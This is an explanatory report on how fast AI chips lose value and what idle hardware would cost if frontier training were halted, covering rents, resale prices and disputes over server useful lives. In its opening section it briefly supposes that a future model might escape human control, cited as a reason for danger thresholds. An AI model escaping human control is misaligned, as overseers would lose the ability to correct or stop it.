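# Depreciation and obsolescence of AI chips left idle by a training halt

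## What does it mean for an AI chip to lose value?

AI accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models, are expensive and lose value quickly. If a company or a government stopped the training of the most capable models, many of these chips could sit idle while newer ones outperformed them. The amount of money wasted would depend on how fast the chips lose value and how much of that loss would have happened without the halt.

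An accelerator speeds up the arithmetic inside AI models, mainly the multiplication of large tables of numbers, by running thousands of small computing cores at the same time. The best-known accelerators are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs); Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another kind. Accelerators outperform ordinary processors at this work by several orders of magnitude, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026). Firms such as Dell and Supermicro build the chips into servers and racks, along with networking, power and cooling parts. Carpinelli and colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, estimate that a rack of 72 GPUs costs about $4.5 million to deploy. Roughly two-thirds of that pays for the rack itself, or a little over $40,000 per GPU, and the rest pays for land, buildings, wiring and cooling.

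Training a frontier model on a single chip would take too long, so developers connect many thousands of chips into a cluster. Each chip does part of the calculation and continually exchanges results with the others over a fast network. A training run therefore ties up the whole cluster for weeks or months, and stopping the run frees all of it at once. Shilov (2026) reported in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data* that clusters of more than 100,000 chips have begun to outgrow the power and cooling of a single data center and spread across several. The research group Epoch AI counted more than 60 very large AI data centers in operation or under construction in July 2026. Their combined capacity equals that of about 12 million Nvidia H100 chips, or roughly 27% of the world's deployed AI computing power, according to Liang (2026) in *US dominates world's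 largest AI data centers as China places three in*. Not all of this hardware trains models, and the same chips can also run finished models to answer requests, which is called inference.

Some researchers want governments or developers to be able to halt large training runs when models come near a danger threshold, meaning a level of capability at which further training looks too risky. For instance, the next model might help an amateur make a biological weapon or might escape human control. Anyone planning such a halt has to say what it would cost. If the cost is low, a halt is easier to call while the evidence of danger is still ambiguous. Companies that would lose a lot of money have a reason to argue that the threshold is further off. In a September forum post, *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Charlie_Guthmann (2026) asked how much the world would lose per unit of time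 if frontier training stopped or slowed, and had seen no great analysis of the question. Idle hardware accounts for only part of that loss, but outsiders can try to estimate that part because chips have purchase prices and rents.

### Wear, obsolescence and the accounting charge

People use the word "depreciation" for physical wear, for obsolescence and for an accounting charge. These can move at quite different speeds.

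Wear is physical damage to a chip's components from heat and electrical stress. It eventually causes some chips to fail, and their computing power is lost until someone repairs or replaces them.

A chip can become obsolete while still working perfectly. The OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for statisticians who estimate national wealth, follows the economists Charles Hulten and Frank Wykoff in defining obsolescence as the loss in value of equipment that no longer suits economic conditions or has technically better alternatives. Nvidia's V100, an accelerator from 2017, is an extreme case. By March 2026 it sold second-hand for $60, 99.4% below its launch price, yet according to *DumpsterCluster* (2026) a cluster of V100s can still serve a language model with 70 billion parameters.

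Trained models are an even clearer example of value lost without wear, since their weights (the numbers that make them up) cannot wear out. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked models sold on a large online marketplace and found that a frontier model's share of revenue halves within about twelve weeks, mostly because rivals release newer ones. They warn that this figure does not apply to GPUs, which are a different kind of asset with a different lifespan. But the same mechanism applies to chips, because buyers of computing compare what is available today, so an unchanged chip can lose value when newer ones appear.

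Alternatives to existing chips arrive quickly. The world's total AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that pace, the chips running today would provide about 30% of total capacity a year from now. That share indicates how quickly a fixed fleet shrinks relative to the total, but it doesn't measure the fleet's value, because demand has grown too.

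Equipment can become obsolete even if no better product appears. The OECD gives the example of a machine that uses a lot of energy and becomes obsolete when energy prices rise. It calls losses from such shifts in prices or demand "disembodied". A training halt could cause this kind of loss, because hardware specialized for large training jobs is worth less if nobody may run them.

Book depreciation is the accounting charge that spreads a machine's price, less whatever the company expects to recover on disposal, over the machine's useful life. The IASB's *International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment* (2003), part of the rules that companies in most countries outside the United States follow, defines depreciation as this "systematic allocation". American rules have the same basis, and the accounting firm PwC quotes their description of depreciation as "a process of allocation,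 not of valuation."

In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, the accounting scholar Rajgopal (2026) illustrates the difference with a $40,000 chip. If its owner assumes a four-year life and charges the same amount each year, the annual expense is $10,000. With an eight-year life, the expense is $5,000, so reported profit is $5,000 a year higher. After two years, the chip's book value is $20,000 under the four-year assumption and $30,000 under the eight-year one. The chip runs at the same speed and would sell for the same price in both cases.

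A longer life does not always mean a smaller charge. Suppose the owner plans to sell the chip after four years and expects to get $20,000 for it. The owner then spreads only the other $20,000 over those four years, and the charge is again $5,000 a year. Cooper (2026) writes in *Hyperscaler depreciation* that useful life for the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centers, is each company's estimate of how long it will use the equipment, not a physical property of the hardware. Investors and cloud companies disagree, sometimes bitterly, about whether the current estimates are realistic.

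Economic depreciation is the actual fall in a chip's value as it ages, from both wear and obsolescence. Statisticians usually define it more narrowly. The OECD counts only the difference in value between a new and an older asset at the same date, and treats a general fall in the price of that type of asset as a separate "holding loss". This definition is useful for estimating how much investment would keep a country's productive capacity intact. But a GPU owner bears both losses, so the whole fall matters when estimating the cost of a halt.

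### A chip is worth the rents it can still earn

Why would anyone pay $40,000 for a chip? Because they expect to earn at least that much from it, after running costs and with some allowance for waiting. Economists write the value of an asset as

V = c₁/(1+r) + c₂/(1+r)² + … + c_T/(1+r)^T

where c₁ is the net rent in the first year, c₂ the net rent in the second, and so on to the last year of use, T. The rate r is the return that the owner could get by putting the money elsewhere. Net rent means what the chip earns less the cost of keeping it in service. An owner who uses the chip instead of renting it out still earns a rent in this sense, in the form of extra profit.

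The OECD's manual gives the example of an asset that lasts eight years and earns a rent of $10 in its first year. The rent then falls to $8.93, $7.80 and eventually $1.44 as the asset becomes steadily less productive. At a 5% return, the asset is worth $40.12 when new. A year later, the first $10 has been earned, the remaining rents are each a year closer, and the asset is worth $32.12. It has lost $8, or a fifth of its value, although its productive capacity fell by only an eighth. An asset can also lose value without losing any capacity. The manual's example is a six-month-old car that drives as well as a new one but sells for 20% less.

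The same formula applies to chips, though their rents shrink mainly because newer hardware does the same work more cheaply, while the old chip still runs as fast as before. The formula also explains why a chip's value can drop suddenly. If a chipmaker announces a much better product for next year, today's rent on the existing chip may not change, but a sensible buyer will pay less for the chip because they now expect c₂ and all later rents to be lower. A shortage can raise expected rents, so an old chip can gain value for a while.

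A chip's value approaches zero once power and cooling cost more than its output earns, "regardless of what the depreciation schedule says", in the words of Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. For the 72-GPU rack, Carpinelli and colleagues put running costs at about $0.2 million a year, against rents of $6.6 million to $10.1 million that big cloud providers quote for an equivalent rack. Large customers negotiate their own terms, so the quoted rents probably overstate what the owner would earn. Even so, rents on a new rack would have to fall a long way before switching it off saved money. That point may come sooner where electricity is scarce, because newer chips do more work per watt and an old chip takes power that a new one could use.

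### Four yardsticks for the same chip

A chip's value probably depends on the method used to measure it. Martin, Nakamura and Soloveichik (2024) note that an asset's market price, its past cost less depreciation and the discounted value of its future benefits give the same figure only under restrictive conditions. Chips seem to fit those conditions poorly, because few are sold second-hand and the technology changes faster than people forecast. Rajgopal complains that people in the debate over chip lives switch between measures without saying so, and he distinguishes four such measures.

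Historical cost is what the company paid for the chip, and book value is that cost minus the charges recorded so far. These figures help hold managers to account because they show how much was spent and how much of it has yet to be charged against profit. Auditors can check the cost against cash paid. But book value doesn't show what the chip is worth now. A chip bought at the height of a shortage stays on the books at a value based on the shortage price.

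An owner deciding whether to keep running a chip or replace it needs to know its value in use, which is the present value of the cash the chip will help the owner's business generate. Rajgopal considers this the right measure for chips whose work has no outside market, such as those that run Meta's ad-ranking systems. Outsiders cannot see a chip's value in use, and it depends on forecasts by managers, who tend to be optimistic.

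Exit value is what an owner could get by selling the chip today. Used-chip prices are the best evidence of it, and hourly rents are a useful clue. But the resale market is thin, and prices swing with shortages and gluts. According to Kroll's *Valuing AI Servers*, resale and income evidence is so limited that most appraisers start with the cost of reproducing or replacing the server and deduct depreciation.

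Replacement value is the cost of buying the same amount of useful work today, with whatever hardware does it best. It comes closest to measuring obsolescence. Suppose two years after our $40,000 purchase, a new chip costs the same and does twice the work. Ignoring differences in power use, the old chip's work would cost about $20,000 to replace, but a company assuming an eight-year life would still have the chip on its books at $30,000. Replacement value is hard to determine in practice because chips also differ in memory, and a new one may need a different building.

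A training halt would affect these figures differently. Historical cost would not change. Value in use would fall by whatever the owner could no longer earn, but exit value might hold up if other buyers still had permitted work for the chips. Replacement value would keep falling as long as chipmakers kept improving their products. Book value can also fall suddenly. Under American rules, as Rajgopal explains, a company must write equipment down to its market value if the book value exceeds the undiscounted cash the company expects from using and eventually disposing of the equipment. Accountants call this an impairment.

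### How much of the loss a halt adds

A working chip loses value too. If the owner of the OECD's asset leaves it idle for the first year, and it ages by the calendar whether or not it runs, then at the end of the year it is worth $32.12, the same as if it had been working. Leaving it idle costs the owner the $10 it would have earned that year.

Leaving the chip idle costs the owner the $10 in rent it would have earned. The $8 fall in value is not an extra cost of idling, because the chip loses that value whether or not it is used. The rent would have covered the $8 and left $2, a 5% return on the money invested.

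The same double counting can happen with share prices and used-chip prices. If everyone learned at the start that the asset would stand idle for a year, buyers would immediately lower their offers from $40.12 to $30.60. The $9.52 difference is the missing $10 of rent, discounted by a year. The price drops before the rent is lost, but both reflect the same loss, so adding them together would count it twice.

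The halt's true cost could still differ from $10. If chips wear out through use, an idle chip keeps some working life it would otherwise have lost, and the halt costs less. But a halt might also persuade buyers that training will stay restricted for years. The asset would then be worth less than $32.12 at the end of the year, and the halt would have caused that extra decline.

Company accounts are a poor guide to the value a chip loses while idle. Under the IASB rules, depreciation continues when an asset falls idle, unless the company calculates it by usage. PwC describes similar American practice for temporary idleness, but adds that a longer stoppage may indicate impairment or be a reason to reconsider the asset's useful life. During a short halt, the $40,000 chip would therefore still add $833 a month to expenses on a four-year life, or $417 on an eight-year life, while earning no revenue.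 The company would have booked the same charge if the chip had been in use, so the charge doesn't measure the cost of the idle month. That cost is what the chip would have earned, less any power and upkeep saved by switching it off.

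## How fast have the rents and resale prices of AI chips fallen?

An idle chip costs its owner the rent it would have earned, and that rent has fallen since 2023. The price of renting Nvidia's H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025, a drop of about 44%. In 2023, when the chip was new and scarce, clouds charged more than $8 an hour to rent one without a commitment. Comparing that price with the $1.70 contract gives a fall of 79%, which overstates the decline because part of the difference is the discount for committing to a year.

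### H100 rents by type of deal

On-demand customers pay a posted hourly price and can leave at any time. Spot customers rent spare chips that the provider can take back at short notice. For recent chips, they pay about half the on-demand price, according to *Blackwell & Vera Rubin GPU Price Increase 2027* (Narahari, 2026), a guide from the GPU marketplace Akash. Contract customers commit to months or years at a privately negotiated price.

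Most spending on chip rentals is under contracts whose prices outsiders rarely see. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates these prices by surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers every month. Its *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that posted prices are a poor substitute because providers leave on-demand prices unchanged for long periods and let the share of chips in use rise or fall instead. The figures below, in dollars per H100 per hour, come from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. Ranges cover the middle half of the market. The composite averages posted and contract prices, giving more weight to the largest cloud providers.

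| Period | Composite | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | – | 2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | 6.62 | – | 2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | 4.77 | 3.90 | 2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.91 | 2.85–3.15 | 1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 3.34 | 2.50–3.00 | 1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | 2.84 | 2.20–3.00 | 1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | 2.80 | sold out | 2.00–2.70 |
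| April 2026 | – | sold out | 2.10–2.70 |

The one-year price rose 38% from its low in October 2025 to a midpoint of $2.35 in March 2026. The composite barely moved over the same months, probably because providers ran out of on-demand chips before they raised their posted prices.

One large seller can also shift an average price. Amazon reportedly cut its H100 prices by about 44% in June 2025, according to Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI*, a market guide from the vendor Luxor. The composite fell from $3.34 in the second quarter to $2.79 in July, while one-year contract prices fell only about 5%.

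Rent measures disagree even within a single month. In December 2025 the composite stood at $2.81 and the middle of the one-year range at about $1.73, while the data firm Silicon Data, cited by Princeton CITP, put the H100 at $2.10. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that by mid-October 2026 an index of actual transactions at neoclouds, the smaller companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, had reached $2.74, while advertised prices that week had a median of $3.53. H100 rents were still rising in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

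### From two prices to a yearly rate

If a price falls from P₀ to P₁ over n years, the average yearly fall d is

d = 1 − (P₁/P₀)^(1/n)

The rate is monthly if n is counted in months. Dividing the yearly rate by 12 gives too low a figure, because each month's percentage applies to a price that has already fallen.

The A100, the generation before the H100, has a longer price history. Amazon charged about $4.10 an hour per A100 when it introduced the chip in late 2020. In 2026 low-cost clouds charged roughly $1.00 to $1.60. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) reports one vendor's October list price as $1.35 to $1.38. At $1.30, the middle of the low-cost range, the price has fallen to 32% of its starting level in about 5.9 years, or by 18% a year (1.6% a month). The yearly fall would be 21% with an end price of $1.00 and 15% with $1.60. Some providers charged as much as $3.43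 in early 2026, so part of the measured fall comes from comparing Amazon with cheaper sellers.

The same calculation for the H100, from $8 in mid-2023 to $2.74 in October 2026, gives a decline of 28% a year, or 2.7% a month. That figure depends heavily on the starting point. The decline is about 14% a year if measured from the on-demand price of $3.90 in the second quarter of 2024, because most of the fall happened in the first year, as the shortage eased.

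Rents on one-year contracts fell more slowly still, by about 21% a year from early 2023 to their low in October 2025. Measured to April 2026, after the rebound, the average decline was about 8% a year. For a company that rents out its fleet on contracts, 8% describes those three years better than 28% does, though projecting either rate forward would be rash.

### How new chips push down the rent of old ones

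If a new chip does twice as much work per hour as an old one, the old one has to rent for about half the new one's price to compete. It has to rent for slightly less than that if it uses more electricity for the same work and the customer pays for power.

Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the same 70-billion-parameter language model on several generations of Nvidia chips. With short prompts and long answers, eight A100s produced 5,366 tokens (fragments of words) a second, eight H100s produced 10,372, and eight B200s (from the next generation, Blackwell) produced 24,695. Speed on this test therefore roughly doubled with each generation. On a smaller model, electricity per token fell by a little under 40% with each generation. Some of the B200's gain probably comes from running newer software than the other two.

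Vendors quote much larger improvements. Philpot repeats a figure of up to 25 times better energy efficiency for Blackwell on specific inference jobs.

Buyers have paid for most of the extra speed, though. An A100 with 40 GB of memory cost about $12,000 at launch and can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. An H100 cost about $32,000 in 2024 and does 989 trillion. A B200 costs about $75,000, including its share of the server, and does 2,250 trillion. That comes to 26, 31 and 30 trillion operations a second per $1,000. Leaving out the server would improve the B200's figure somewhat, but the price of arithmetic has still fallen far less than chip speed has risen. Much of the newer chips' advantage comes from savings on power and space and from larger, faster memory.

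In August 2026, H100 rents were holding up well against those of the chip's successor, the B200. Narahari gives median on-demand prices of $3.38 for an H100 and $6.22 for a B200, from an index of 69 providers. If the B200 does 2.4 times the work, an H100 would have to rent for about $2.60 to cost the same per unit of work, and the median H100 price was 30% higher than that. Availability may explain part of the premium, since more of the H100 listings had chips in stock. The type of job also matters, and SemiAnalysis reports that H100s can still offer the best value for some training work.

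### Why rents rose in 2026

Rents for Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, fell through October 2025, then rose after Blackwell chips shipped in volume. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said that year that once Blackwell shipped in volume "you couldn't even give Hoppers away." SemiAnalysis quoted the remark while arguing that technological improvement would keep pushing rents down.

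SemiAnalysis attributes the reversal mainly to demand. Coding agents, programs that carry out long software tasks with little supervision, use far more tokens than a chat does. The use of image and video generators also grew quickly, as did the use of openly available models that anyone can run on rented chips. AI companies already renting H100 clusters renewed their contracts, sometimes at the rate agreed two or three years earlier, so those chips did not return to the market.

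Supply tightened at the same time. Memory prices were heading for four to five times their level of a year earlier, and server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud operators delayed or cancelled new clusters. SemiAnalysis found that by March, customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

SemiAnalysis sells pricing data and helps to arrange rentals, and in the same report it forecast further increases. Later figures from other sources also suggest that rents rose. Using an index from the firm Ornn, the venture investor Tunguz (2026) reports that the B200's spot price rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April. EconoTimes put the B200's implied rent at $9.52 on November 28. These indexes measure different things, so the size of the rise between them is uncertain, but no plausible difference in method would turn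 it into a fall.

An older chip's rent can rise while still falling relative to a newer chip's. The gap between the H200 and the newer B200 was narrowest in November 2025, when a B200 rented for $0.28 an hour more. By late April 2026 the gap was $1.80, according to Tunguz, who reads it as a sign of depreciation. The H200 then rented for about $3.15 an hour, or 64% of the B200's rent.

Higher prices for new hardware may keep rents on older chips up for a while longer. Narahari cites August reports by Bloomberg and The Information that Nvidia servers shipping in early 2027 would cost around 15% to 17% more. He also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that a rack of Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, costs about $7.8 million, compared with $4 million for a current rack. Cloud providers that pay those prices for new capacity will charge more for it, so owners of older chips can charge more too.

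### The running cost sets a floor

Rents could fall almost to the cost of running a rack. A powered and cooled rack has almost no use except to earn rent, as *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out, so its owner is better off renting it out at any price above its running cost than leaving it idle.

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a 72-GPU rack costs $0.2 million a year to run, which comes to about $0.32 per GPU per hour. A rough calculation for the H100 gives a similar figure. Nvidia rates its eight-H100 server at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip. At the US industrial electricity price that Cao and colleagues use, 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs about $0.15 per chip per hour. If space and cooling in someone else's data center cost another $150 a month per kilowatt, that adds about $0.26 an hour, for a total of just over $0.40.

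At $2.74 an hour, the H100 rents for more than six times its running cost. If its rent fell by 28% every year, it would take nearly six years to reach that cost, about $0.40 an hour. Smaller chips can rent for less and still cover their running costs. Nvidia's T4, released in 2018, draws about 70 watts, which is less than a cent's worth of electricity an hour. Philpot reports that it still rents for around $0.15 an hour.

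A chip's economic life can end well before its rent falls to the cost of its power, because customers may have a cheaper way to do the same work. In Cao and colleagues' figures, a 70-billion-parameter model running on V100s with long prompts used $0.20 of US electricity per million tokens. Buying new B200s and powering them for three years cost $0.18 per million tokens, and used H100s cost $0.09, so even a free V100 was too expensive for that job. With short prompts and long answers, the V100s cost $0.15 including their purchase price, slightly less than the H100s at $0.16. The comparison counts only chips and electricity, so it understates the relative cost of V100s, which need many more machines and much more floor space.

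### What used chips sell for

Resale prices have fallen further than rents. Cao and colleagues collected eBay prices for two Nvidia accelerators, the V100 with 16 GB of memory and the A100 with 40 GB. By March 2026, the V100 had fallen from $10,000 at its release in May 2018 to $60, a loss of 99.4%. The A100 had fallen from $12,000 in May 2020 to $1,900, a loss of 84.2%. At a compound annual rate, the V100 lost an average of 48% a year and the A100 lost 27%.

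The A100's resale price thus fell faster than its rent, which fell 18% a year. This should be expected, because an older chip rents for less and has fewer years left to be rented.

Cao and colleagues fitted their prices with a curve known as a stretched exponential:

P(t) = P₀ · e^(−(t/τ)^β)

Here P₀ is the launch price, t is the time since release in months, and τ (tau) is the age at which the price has dropped to 37% of its launch level. The estimated τ is 48.3 months for the V100 and 61.7 months for the A100.

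The exponent β controls whether the decline speeds up. A chip loses the same percentage of its remaining value every month if β equals one, and a growing percentage if β is higher. The fitted exponents are 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100. On the A100's curve, the chip loses about 20% of its remaining value in its fourth year, 43% in its fifth and 69% in its sixth.

If that acceleration is real, a chip that enters a long halt at age four would be losing value much faster by the end. The evidence for it is thin, though, because Cao and colleagues have no prices from the first three or four years after each release, when the big data centers were still using the chips. The flat early part of the curve is based only on the launch price. The curve implies that the A100 lost only 8% of its value in its first three years. But used H100s sold for about $18,500 in March 2026, three years after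 release, which was 42% below their 2024 list price.

The V100 curve also fits badly with what Cao and colleagues themselves paid. They bought V100s for $215 each in May 2024, when the curve gives about $715. With $215 as the price for that date, the V100's price fell by 47% a year over the first six years and by 50% a year over the next 22 months, so a near-constant percentage loss would describe its history about as well as an accelerating one. They may have got a discount for buying in bulk, but the $60 price for 2026 is also a bulk price.

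Extending the A100 curve also gives an odd result, a value of about $500 per chip by December 2026. A100s were renting for $1.35 an hour in October, and at that rate about 370 hours of rent would cover that price. Philpot expected used A100 prices to fall by only 10% to 15% over 2026.

### Why dealers ask four times as much for an A100

Dealers quote A100 prices far above $1,900. Philpot lists refurbished 40 GB cards at about $7,800, and the vendor IntuitionLabs (2026) gives the same figure for September 2026. At that price, the A100 would have lost only about 7% of its value a year since launch.

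Both figures are for 40 GB chips, so memory does not explain this gap, though it explains some of the spread in quoted prices. Cao and colleagues price the 80 GB version at $5,800 second-hand, while Philpot found it at $18,900 from a dealer.

Whether the chip is sold as a card or a module probably matters more. Nvidia sold the A100 both as a PCIe card, which plugs into a slot in an ordinary server, and as an SXM module, which mounts on a special board that usually carries four or eight of them. A small company can put a PCIe card in a server it already owns, but SXM modules need a matching server, so fewer people want to buy them without one. The $18,900 dealer price was for a PCIe card, while Philpot found a used board with eight A100s on eBay for about $14,500, or $1,800 per chip, which is almost exactly the price on Cao and colleagues' curve.

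A dealer's price also covers testing and sometimes a warranty. For the H100, Philpot puts the gap between refurbished and used at 15 to 25 percentage points, too small to explain the difference between $1,900 and $7,800. Dealers also list asking prices, and private sales can close well below those. Large training clusters mostly use SXM modules, so the lower price is a better estimate of what their owners could get by selling.

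The resale price of a loose chip is a poor guide to what it is worth to an owner who keeps it. An A100 that sells for $1,900 would bring in that much rent in two months if it were rented around the clock at $1.35 an hour. Loose chips sell for so little because the buyer still needs servers, networking, a powered building and customers. Cape Fear Advisors note that operators rarely dismantle or move an installed rack, since the powered space around it is often scarcer than the rack itself. Rent is the better measure of value for a fleet that sits idle during a halt and is then used again.

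### Futures markets do not yet give a forecast

A futures contract sets a price today for delivery or settlement later. If futures for an hour of H100 rental next December traded at 20% below the current rent, that would suggest traders expected rents to fall by roughly 20%. No such price is available yet. *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October* (Dina, 2026) reported in August that CME, the large Chicago exchange group, planned to list futures on H100 and B200 rents from October 5, 2026. The plan stalled because CME lacked approval from the US regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, according to *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* (Campbell).

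In November the regulator extended its review by at least 60 days, which pushes the first trades into 2027. It worries that rental prices are opaque and that a few dominant suppliers could manipulate them, according to 金融界's *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫* (2026), a Chinese news item relaying the Financial Times. CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, has objected that the prediction market Kalshi already offers a similar product, according to Bautzer's *CFTC accused of 'double standards' on compute futures* (2026). Two other exchanges, Nodal and Architect, are also seeking approval, according to Srinivasan's *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures* (2026).

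Discounts for one-year commitments give a rougher estimate of how far customers expect rents to fall. A customer who expects rents to fall steadily by 28% over the coming year expects to pay about 15% less than today's price on average, so she should want roughly that discount to sign for a year. Narahari reports that one-year H100 discounts run from single digits to the low teens. A 5% discount would match an expected fall of about 10% over the year, and a 13% discount would match a fall of about 25%. Providers also give discounts because a committed customer saves them from having empty machines, so the expected fall could be smaller than these estimates. It could also be larger, because customers in a shortage will accept a smaller discount to be sure of getting chips.

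## Why do investors and cloud companies disagree about how long a GPU lasts?

In their accounts, companies estimate how many years they will use their GPUs. Most of the largest owners assume five or six. Michael Burry, the investor made famous by *The Big Short*, thinks two or three is more accurate. He estimates that the largest companies will understate their depreciation by $176 billion from 2026 to 2028 as a result. The companies and their supplier Nvidia reply that chips older than three years are still in use. The two sides are partly arguing about different things, since a company can buy new chips every two or three years and still use each one for six.

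### From four years to six

Sean (2026), in *GPU Depreciation Explained*, notes that none of the big buyers reports a separate useful life for GPUs, because they count them among their servers and network equipment. The published useful lives therefore also cover ordinary servers, which probably made up most of the equipment when the first extensions took effect.

Three or four years used to be a common useful life for a server, according to Cooper. National Law Review's *The Useful Lives of GPUs* (2025) reports that many large technology companies steadily lengthened it between 2020 and 2024. The table shows how six of the changes since 2022 affected profit in their first year. Amazon's figures come from Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*, which contains extracts from the company's filings. Alphabet's come from its results for 2023, CoreWeave's from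 Sean, and Meta's from its annual report for 2025, which Hudson Labs also quotes.

| In effect from | Company | Change in useful life | Depreciation | Net income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Amazon | Servers 4 to 5 years, network equipment 5 to 6 | −$3.6 billion | +$2.8 billion |
| January 2023 | Alphabet | Servers 4 to 6 years, some network equipment 5 to 6 | −$3.9 billion | +$3.0 billion |
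| January 2023 | CoreWeave | Technology equipment 5 to 6 years | −$20 million (all expenses) | – |
| January 2024 | Amazon | Servers 5 to 6 years | −$3.2 billion | +$2.5 billion |
| January 2025 | Amazon | Some servers and network equipment 6 to 5 years | +$1.4 billion | −$1.0 billion |
| January 2025 | Meta | Most servers and network equipment to 5.5 years | −$2.92 billion | +$2.59 billion |

Microsoft extended the useful life of its servers and network equipment from four years to six in July 2022. It cited better software for running them as one reason, according to Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years*. Meta announced a five-year server life in early 2023, one day before Alphabet announced six years, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Google increases server life to six years will save billions of dollars* (2023).

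The first-year effects are large partly because companies that revise a chip's estimated life spread its remaining book value over the years that now remain, without restating earlier years. Suppose a company depreciates a $40,000 chip over four years. After two years, it has $20,000 left to charge, at $10,000 a year. If it then extends the life to six years, four years remain and the annual charge halves to $5,000. The same extension would cut the annual charge on a new $40,000 chip by only a third, to $6,667. Cooper regards this treatment of revised estimates as a bigger problem for investors than the honesty of the estimates.

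CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out GPUs, saved only $20 million in 2023 by assuming a six-year life, because it was still small. The assumption matters much more now. GPUs are a larger expense relative to revenue for such companies than for the hyperscalers.

### Amazon and Meta move in opposite directions

Amazon's *Notes to Consolidated Financial Statements* for 2025 attribute the January 2025 cut to an "increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. Amazon also decided to retire some equipment early and recorded about $920 million of accelerated depreciation and related charges. Deep Quarry, a newsletter about company filings, reports that Amazon recorded those charges in the last quarter of 2024 and expected a further $0.6 billion reduction in its 2025 operating income.

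Meta's extension took effect on the same day as Amazon's cut. Meta (2025) told investors to expect about $2.9 billion less depreciation in 2025, counting only equipment already in service at the end of 2024. Servers bought during 2025 also got the longer life, so the full effect was probably larger. Meta's depreciation was $3.96 billion in the third quarter of 2024 and $3.84 billion in the first quarter of 2025, although the company kept buying servers in between.

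Amazon cut its estimate to five years for the equipment it reassessed, and Meta raised its estimate to five and a half, so the two companies ended up close together. Some commentators took the contrast as proof that managers pick whatever useful life suits their earnings, but a difference between the two businesses could justify the remaining gap. Amazon rents chips to customers who can switch to newer ones, while Meta uses its chips for its own services and can decide which jobs an old chip is good enough for.

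Amazon's cut also cost its cloud division, AWS, fairly little. It added $889 million to depreciation in the first nine months of 2025. Even if all of that fell on AWS, it was about 6% of the division's depreciation and less than 3% of its operating income. Growth raised depreciation far more, with AWS's quarterly total going from $4.4 billion in early 2025 to $7.3 billion a year later.

### Burry's $176 billion

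On November 10, 2025, Burry posted his estimate on Twitter. He called stretching asset lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimates that companies replace their hardware every two to three years, and he treats that cycle as the hardware's economic life. If servers last three years and a company spreads their cost over six, it records only half the proper expense in each of the first three years.

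His estimate depends on equipment lasting only two to three years, but its size is plausible if that premise is right. Servers that cost $1 billion add $333 million a year to expenses if depreciated over three years and $167 million if depreciated over six, a difference of about $167 million a year. An understatement of $176 billion over three years, or $59 billion a year, would therefore take about $350 billion of equipment in its first three years of use. In practice it would take somewhat more, because a company using three-year lives would have finished depreciating its older equipment. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that the four largest buyers told investors to expect about $670 billion of capital spending in 2026, after $380 billion in 2025. Microsoft (2026) put roughly two-thirds of its second-quarter spending into short-lived equipment, mainly processors. If the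 others spend in similar proportions, the four companies' purchases of such equipment in 2026 alone will come to well over $350 billion.

Even if Burry is right about how long the servers last, the longer schedule only delays the expense, because both schedules eventually charge the full $1 billion. If the servers turned out to be worthless after three years, a company on a six-year schedule would have to write off the remaining $500 million then. Its profits would look too high from 2026 to 2028 and too low later.

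Nvidia answered that customers depreciate GPUs over four to six years because they have seen how long the chips last and stay in use, CNBC reported that month. Nvidia benefits if buyers believe this, and Jensen Huang's remark that year about being unable to give Hoppers away is closer to Burry's position.

Owners' use of old chips is better evidence of how long they last than Nvidia's claims. Zeoli reports that CoreWeave signed a contract in August 2026 to rent out A100s until 2029. Even an A100 bought in 2023 would be about six years old by then. Alphabet's head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were running at full utilization. Google Cloud shut down its last P100s, an earlier Nvidia accelerator, in September 2026, nine years after the chip's launch. Microsoft's cloud retired the V100 after eight years.

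Those ages are a little misleading, because they are counted from the chip's launch, and cloud companies keep buying a chip for years afterward. A V100 installed in 2020 had been in use for only five years when Microsoft retired that model in 2025. We also can't work out what share of the original fleet is still running just from knowing that some old chips are.

Rajgopal objects to both sides' evidence, arguing that a company's accounting can be wrong even if its old chips still work, and that old chips can keep their value even if they are replaced quickly. He would ask separately whether a company depreciates its chips too slowly, whether it spends enough to keep up, and whether its investment earns more than its cost of capital.

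Burry's replacement cycle is mostly evidence about how much a company must spend to keep up. Rajgopal applies Warren Buffett's idea that a business must spend a certain amount just to hold its competitive position and sales volume. That amount can exceed the depreciation charge. A developer might have to buy new GPUs every two years to train competitive models, while using its older ones to answer requests for another four. Its spending would then follow Burry's cycle, but a six-year life for each chip would still be accurate.

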